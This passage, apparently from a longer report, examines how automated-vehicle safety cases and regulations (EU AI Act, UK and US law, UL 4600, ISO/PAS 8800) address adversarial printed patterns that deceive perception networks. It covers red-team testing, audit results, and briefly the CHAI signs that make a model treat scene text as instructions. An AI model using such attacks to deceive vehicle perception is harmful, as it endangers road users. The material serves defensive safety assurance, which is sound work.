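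Little has come of this link so far. The European Commission adopted the amendment of March 2026 under the power that Article 109 refers to, but none of the amendment's recitals mentions the AI Act. The omission wasn't a breach, because most of the Act wasn't due to apply until August 2026.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act matter for carmakers only if they affect this division. A later date for the high-risk duties makes no difference, because Article 2(2) determines which articles apply to vehicles, not when they apply. Article 15 would bind a carmaker directly only if lawmakers added it to the short list in Article 2(2) or moved vehicle approval to Section A. Either change would appear in the consolidated text.

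### Britain and the United States

Great Britain has a separate scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into operation in the second half of 2027. A company will need authorisation for a self-driving vehicle and will be responsible for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles under which such vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As with the UN regulation, it is unclear whether a car can meet this standard on average while a poster still deceives it. For attackers, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally put something on or over a road, or to interfere with traffic signs or lights, if this is obviously dangerous. The offence may cover many printed patterns, but it places no duty on the manufacturer.

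The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The road safety authority NHTSA invited comments on the draft global regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment*. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, this draft also relies on a safety case instead of a single measure of performance. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists planned chapters on safety cases and testing methods, among others, but none specifically on cybersecurity. The comment period runs until July 2027. NHTSA can still require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. It could try to treat a car's weakness to printed patterns as such a defect, but probably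 only after someone had demonstrated the weakness in a car already on the road.

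## What a safety case would have to show about adversarial patterns

The new United Nations regulation on automated driving does not prescribe any tests with printed patterns, so a manufacturer has to work out what its safety case should claim about them and what evidence would support the claim.

### Claim, argument and evidence

In a safety case, the claim is a statement about the vehicle, such as "the car detects stop signs in time to stop". The evidence is test results, proofs and records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Detecting 1,000 out of 1,000 stop signs on a test track supports a claim about city streets only if the signs, light and speeds were similar, and the argument has to include grounds for believing they were. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), a safety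 case concerns a particular application in a specified environment, so "the car is safe" is too vague a claim.

Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides ready-made argument structures for systems with learned components. *The missing link* (2021) offers an argument structure for perception components and warns that rigour is hard to ensure when the steps of the argument depend on informal reasoning.

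Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for a stop-sign detector. An analysis of the whole vehicle first sets a limit on how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. To meet this limit, the detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins translates these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the detector must maintain across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. In the test with simulated haze, the chosen network maintained this precision up to a haze level of 0.5.

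The list contains no computed patterns, and adding them wouldn't be enough. Haze level is a single number, so engineers can test the detector across its whole range and see where it fails, but a colour patch 30 pixels square has 2,700 values, with too many combinations to test. The 95 percent requirement is also an average over frames. If one stop sign in twenty carried a patch that hid it in every frame, the detector could miss that sign every time and still meet the requirement.

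### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that each requirement comes with a list of "prompt elements" to remind the team of topics that may matter for its vehicle. The standard's third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes these lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

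UL 4600 requires a general security plan but leaves most details of information security to other standards. It does cover foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. A poster under a traffic light does no damage, but it is arguably foreseeable abuse now that researchers have published the attack. The standard also includes infrastructure in the assessment when a vehicle's safety depends on it. A safety case that ignored the poster would therefore be hard to defend under UL 4600.

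ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in series-production vehicles. It contains no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, on the grounds that AI has too many applications and the technology changes too quickly. Instead, it sets out principles from which each project must build its own safety argument. Because it extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a manufacturer that follows it may still have to decide whether its safety or its security department is responsible for a printed pattern.

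ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole driving system at Levels 3 and 4. Its table of contents lists a layered safety case, the choice of criteria for acceptable risk, and cybersecurity monitoring after the vehicle goes into service. The standard doesn't apply to systems that were already in operation or under development when it appeared in April 2025, and ISO has since marked it for revision. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats the two standards as complementary.

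### An argument for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a driverless shuttle that travels at up to 50 km/h on the mapped streets of one city. The top claim of its safety case is that a computed pattern in the shuttle's view creates no unreasonable risk within the operational design domain.

The manufacturer can't make this claim true by limiting the domain to streets without adversarial patterns. A limit to dry weather works because the shuttle can detect rain and stop service. The shuttle would have to recognise adversarial patterns to stay within a limit that excludes them, and that is the problem the manufacturer is trying to solve.

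The claim depends on five premises: the manufacturer has considered an adequate list of attacks; the perception errors these attacks cause stay within a known limit; the rest of the system can tolerate errors up to that limit; if it can't, the shuttle reaches a safe state in time; and after approval, the manufacturer notices and responds to new attacks.

**An adequate list.** The manufacturer could set out possible attacks in a grid, which would stay useful longer than a review of published attacks. The rows could list errors (the system misses an object, invents one, mislabels one or misjudges its distance), and the columns could list places where someone could put a pattern (the road, a sign, another vehicle, a person's clothing or the shuttle's own lens). The manufacturer would need an answer for each of the 20 combinations, even where no one has yet published an attack. The grid could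 still leave out attacks that its designers hadn't thought of. For example, the CHAI signs, which make a model treat text in the scene as an instruction, don't fit any of the four kinds of error.

**A limit on the error.** The manufacturer needs people who know the network and its defences to search hard for damaging patterns. A search can show that errors of a certain size are possible, but only a proof can rule out larger ones. The certified defences described earlier provide such proofs only for patches up to a fixed share of the picture, and a poster exceeds that share as the shuttle approaches. For most errors, the manufacturer will therefore have to claim a limit that no search has exceeded so far.

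**Containment.** The planner can allow for an error if its limit is known. At 50 km/h, the shuttle needs about 12 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², ignoring the delay before the brakes engage. If the perception system never overestimates a distance by more than 20 percent, the planner can brake when an obstacle appears to be 14.5 metres away, because the true distance is then at least 12 metres. If the error can reach 36 percent, as with the scratched lens covers, the planner has to brake at an apparent distance of 16.4 metres. No such margin helps if a pedestrian is missing from the list of detected objects altogether, so the detection has to come from another sensor or an earlier frame.

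Tests of the complete vehicle on a closed track, like the one in Karlsruhe, are the best evidence for containment, but simulations can cover more situations. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated attacks on a widely used driver assistance system combined with various safety mechanisms. They found that timely intervention by the driver and by automatic systems was important for preventing accidents, but that engineers need to resolve conflicts between these interventions. A driverless shuttle lacks the protection of a driver who can intervene.

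An attacker can also look for a situation in which the safeguards fail. The Karlsruhe car handled the poster at a junction with several traffic lights for its lane, but sometimes failed at a single light in cloudy weather. Averaging the results over many junctions would hide this failure.

In Hawkins's example, the software can reject images that are too dark or noisy or that show camera damage, and a rejection can trigger a safe state. But a camera filming a poster produces a sharp, well-exposed image, so the shuttle needs a different trigger, such as a contradiction between camera and lidar data. The manufacturer can create such contradictions and test how quickly the shuttle stops. However, an attacker may want the shuttle to stop and could use a cheap poster to halt every shuttle on the route. A vehicle standing in a traffic lane is itself a hazard, so the manufacturer would have to show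 that forced stops are rare and that the shuttle stops somewhere acceptable.

The manufacturer could hold drills for new attacks. Engineers would insert a new pattern into recorded drives without telling the monitoring team, then measure how long the team took to notice. Real attacks may be harder to find because they look like ordinary missed detections in the log. Having a fleet makes the search easier if the pattern stays in one place, because several shuttles will make the same mistake there, but it doesn't help if the pattern is on a moving vehicle.

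Repairs also take time. Slides from NIST, the American standards institute, describe adversarial training as the most robust approach but call it "reactive" in the automotive setting. Restricting where the shuttle may drive is quicker than retraining its network.

One working safeguard may be enough against a given attack, whether it is a small error, a second sensor or a timely stop. But if an attack is missing from the list of attacks, the manufacturer has probably tested none of the safeguards against it, and only the monitoring is left.

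### Why 3,000 harmless patterns prove so little

Suppose the manufacturer generates 3,000 patterns at random, shows each to the shuttle once and observes no dangerous error. If a share *p* of all random patterns caused one, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the upper limit with 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

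At most about 0.1 percent of random patterns are therefore dangerous, but an attacker won't pick one at random. If *F*(*q*) is the chance that pattern *q* causes dangerous driving, the test estimates the average of *F*(*q*) over random patterns, while the attacker looks for its maximum. The average can be almost zero even when the maximum is close to 1.

The earlier example of a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels shows how much random testing can miss compared with a deliberate search. A random perturbation typically moved the score by 0.02, while an aligned one of the same strength moved it by 2, and a change of 1 was enough to change the label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of random terms, puts the chance that a random perturbation moves the score that far below 1 in 10⁵⁴⁰. Three trillion random tests would almost certainly not find a perturbation that changes the label,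 but a program with access to the weights finds one in a single step.

Random testing can miss a dangerous pattern that a search would find, even when there are far fewer patterns to choose from. The stereo-depth attack that needed no pixel optimisation searched about 44,000 combinations of visual attributes. If exactly one of them were dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 6.8 percent chance of including it, while a program that tried them all would be certain to find it.

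The manufacturer should therefore test with patterns from a search aimed at its own system. Random patterns are still useful as a control, as in the DERAIL experiments. A failed search doesn't prove that no dangerous pattern exists, so the safety case should report how thorough the search was, including the number of steps and starting points. If the damage was still growing when the search ended, the search was too short.

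A proof, where one exists, sets a lower limit on accuracy under attack. PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 percent of unaltered images correctly and could guarantee a correct label for 62.1 percent under any single patch of the assumed size. Its accuracy against the best possible attacker must therefore be at least 62.1 percent, and it can't exceed 83.9 percent because the attacker can always leave the image unaltered. Testing with attacks can reduce the upper limit but can't raise the lower one, even if every attack fails.

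The same reasoning applies to crash-free mileage. If a fleet drives *N* kilometres without a serious crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on its serious crash rate is about 3/*N* per kilometre. After 10 million kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as one crash per 3.3 million kilometres. If human drivers had one serious crash per 100 million kilometres (an invented figure), the fleet would need 300 million crash-free kilometres to show with the same confidence that it was no worse.

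For adversarial patterns, mileage is even weaker evidence, because only encounters with a pattern test the system. If the fleet has met three patterns and handled all of them, the upper limit on the failure rate is 63 percent. If it has met none, the limit is 100 percent, however far the shuttles have driven. The manufacturer probably doesn't know how many patterns the fleet has met. Past encounters also wouldn't predict future ones, because attackers may copy a pattern once it has worked.

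### What German auditors have tried

The German research project KI Absicherung (2019 to 2022), led by Volkswagen and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, worked on safety arguments for neural networks that detect pedestrians. A separate project audited a network with a simpler task, classifying German traffic signs. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, 2023), from the car supplier ZF, the BSI and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, wrote 50 requirements for learned systems in vehicles and tried out three of them on this network.

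For each requirement, the auditors choose the parameters and justify them, describe the procedure and then give a verdict:

| Requirement | What the auditors did | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay within the allowed worst-case error (here, more than 90 percent accuracy) | Simulated heavy rain | About 79 percent | Fail |
| The same | Projected gradient descent on the image data | About 21 percent | Fail |
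| Keep training, test and evaluation data independent | Checked documents, code and data | Three separate sets | Pass |
| Explain the network's decisions | Examined heat maps for 60 images per class | Network relied on the centre of the image | Pass |

The first two rows show the difference between random testing and a search. The rain test used 2,580 images, so its margin of error is about ±1.6 percentage points, at least for this simulation of rain. The 21 percent figure has no comparable margin, because a better search could lower it but not raise it.

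The figure is also oddly high. The team allowed a perturbation of 0.3, which is about 76 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to each pixel. At that limit, a good search usually leaves an undefended network with almost no correct answers. The search may have been short, or the team may have measured the limit differently. This network failed anyway, but a slightly more robust one might pass a weak search. Meeting a 90 percent requirement therefore shows little unless the auditors also specify the search.

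The heat maps show which parts of an image most influenced the network. They revealed nothing suspicious, yet the network still failed badly under attack. A network can evidently base its output on the sign and still misclassify it.

Alagarswamy and colleagues present the audit as a demonstration of the method. They chose the 90 percent threshold only as an example, and they note that physical attacks are a larger threat than the digital one they tested. Of ten candidate functions, they chose the traffic-sign assistant, which they rated simple to audit and low in safety relevance. They rated the detection of road users, another candidate, as complex and highly relevant to safety.

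In *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the BSI describes the results as a first step towards a technical guideline. According to B2B Cyber Security, a trade news site, a follow-up project called AIMobilityAudit is meant to develop concrete test criteria. The testing company TÜV NORD has already assessed a safety case on a trial basis, but for a driverless regional train. Its *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* describes how the company collected test criteria from standards and similar sources. A train can't swerve and doesn't share most of its route with pedestrians, so criteria for cars would have to differ.

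Fraunhofer HHI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), a white paper written with the BSI and the association of TÜV testing companies, calls for audit methods that can give guarantees. The traffic-sign audit can show that a network is vulnerable to computed attacks, but it can't guarantee that a network is robust to them.

### How much to demand

A manufacturer could give three reasons why a safety case should have to show little about adversarial patterns. Human drivers can also be deceived, and they are still allowed to drive. Sabotage is a crime, so the police should deal with it. And anyone who wants to cause a crash has simpler methods, such as stealing a stop sign or dropping a stone from a bridge.

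None of the standards or audit papers described here makes this case for adversarial patterns, though some statements lend it some support. In 2019 the Max Planck researchers judged the risk their patch posed to cars on the road to be extremely low. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) to duplicate checks that create work without making vehicles safer. The objection concerns approval procedures in general, but a manufacturer could raise it against tests for an attack that nobody has yet seen on the road.

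The BSI takes the opposite position and wants driving systems to show "maximum resilience" against adversarial attacks, because a wrong decision could have serious consequences. DEKRA (2025) also calls for strict testing and warns that the failure of AI systems "can never be ruled out". DEKRA sells vehicle testing, so it has a commercial interest, but its warning is plausible and implies that no test can guarantee safety.

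The comparison with human drivers works for a convincing fake but not for the Karlsruhe poster, which wouldn't deceive a person. The manufacturer can reply that its shuttle may still be safer overall, which is a good argument as long as attacks are rare. But attacks may become more common if a pattern works well, because people then have a reason to use it.

A safety case also can't rely much on the fact that sabotage is a crime. Cars have locks even though theft is illegal. The threat of punishment is a weak deterrent when the culprit is hard to find, and someone can hang up a poster at night and be far away when a car reacts to it.

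The argument about simpler sabotage is the most persuasive, because making the network more robust gains little if an attacker can achieve the same effect by throwing a sheet over the traffic light. But a dropped stone hits one car, while anyone with the image file can print the same pattern a thousand times, and all cars with the same software may react to it in the same way. Suppose 1,000 human drivers pass a confusing sign and each has an independent 1 percent chance of misreading it. About 10 will misread it, and more than 30 almost never will. If instead there is a 1 percent chance that a pattern deceives the network shared by 1,000 cars, the average is also 10, but either all the cars are deceived or none are.

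A physical pattern that deceives every car of one model at one junction may have no effect at the next, because the light and the viewing angle differ. Testers could measure this by putting the same print in several places, and an authority could demand more from the safety case if the pattern works in most of them.

"Maximum resilience" is hard to use as a test criterion because it doesn't specify the attacker or the amount of effort. A more practical criterion might be that a computed pattern shouldn't cause much more danger than a plain board or an ordinary picture of the same size in the same place. This accounts for the argument about simpler sabotage, since it covers only the danger that the computation adds. The criterion would also need an absolute limit. One detector in the road-poster experiments reported false objects almost as often for flat photographs of vehicles (45 percent)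 as for computed posters (49 percent), so it would have met the relative criterion despite being easy to deceive.

### Who should test, and with what access

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can work for the manufacturer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team judge its technical content. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that content to anyone outside. This seems inadequate for adversarial patterns, because an assessor could confirm that the safety case includes a search for damaging patterns without knowing whether the search was done well.

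An outside tester who has only the finished car can print patterns computed on public networks. A car that resists them, as most of the four commercially available cars did, may do so only because the patterns transfer poorly to its network. A tester who also has the network's scores can aim the search at the car's own network, as the Bochum infrared study did with its test networks. A tester who has the weights and a description of the defences can run the strongest search, which is the relevant test if somebody later extracts the software from a car.

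Manufacturers have a legitimate reason to refuse to share a network's weights, because any copy outside the company could leak. The tester could instead bring the program that searches for adversarial patterns to the manufacturer, run it there and leave with only the results and the patterns. Some of the patterns should stay secret from the developers, who might otherwise train the network on them. The tester would then print the most damaging patterns and try them on a closed track, because a digital test doesn't show whether the vehicle brakes.

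In Germany, two authorities review such a shuttle before it can operate. Bitkom wants the local authority, which approves the operating area, to check only whether the infrastructure is suitable, without reassessing the vehicle's technical performance. That division could work for adversarial patterns. The Federal Motor Transport Authority would examine the tests of the vehicle, and the local authority would look for weak points such as junctions with a single traffic light. But if the federal authority never asked for tests with patterns, the local authority couldn't make up for the missing tests.

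### When an update reopens the case

Updating the entertainment software shouldn't affect the argument about adversarial patterns, provided that it is separate from the driving system. New weights for the detector do affect the argument, because every earlier search for such patterns targeted the old weights. Smaller changes can matter too. If engineers raise the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 to reduce needless braking, the detector will no longer report a pedestrian whose score a patch has lowered to 0.55, even though the network hasn't changed.

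Two standards have sections relevant to keeping a safety case up to date. ISO/PAS 8800 has one on retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment, and another on re-evaluating the safety argument at regular intervals. ISO/TS 5083 has one on managing changes while vehicles are in service.

After retraining a detector, engineers could start by testing it on the patterns that worked against earlier versions. They would need to keep all of these patterns, because a detector hardened only against the newest patches can become more vulnerable to older ones. But a good result can be misleading, because the old patterns were fitted to earlier weights. They may fail simply because they don't transfer to the new weights, while a newly fitted pattern would work as well as the old ones did before retraining.

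The update therefore needs a new search. Each patch took three and a half hours in the Karlsruhe hardening experiments. At that rate, 100 new patches would take 350 hours on one graphics card, or less than a day on 16. Track tests take longer, so engineers could reserve them for the patches that did the most damage in digital tests.

Shuttles that stay in service while the manufacturer tests an urgent repair still have the old weakness. If the weakness occurs only at certain junctions, the manufacturer can take the shuttles off those routes until the tests are complete. But if someone can carry the pattern on a vehicle or a coat, it could appear on any route, and the manufacturer has to choose between suspending the service and installing an update it hasn't fully tested.
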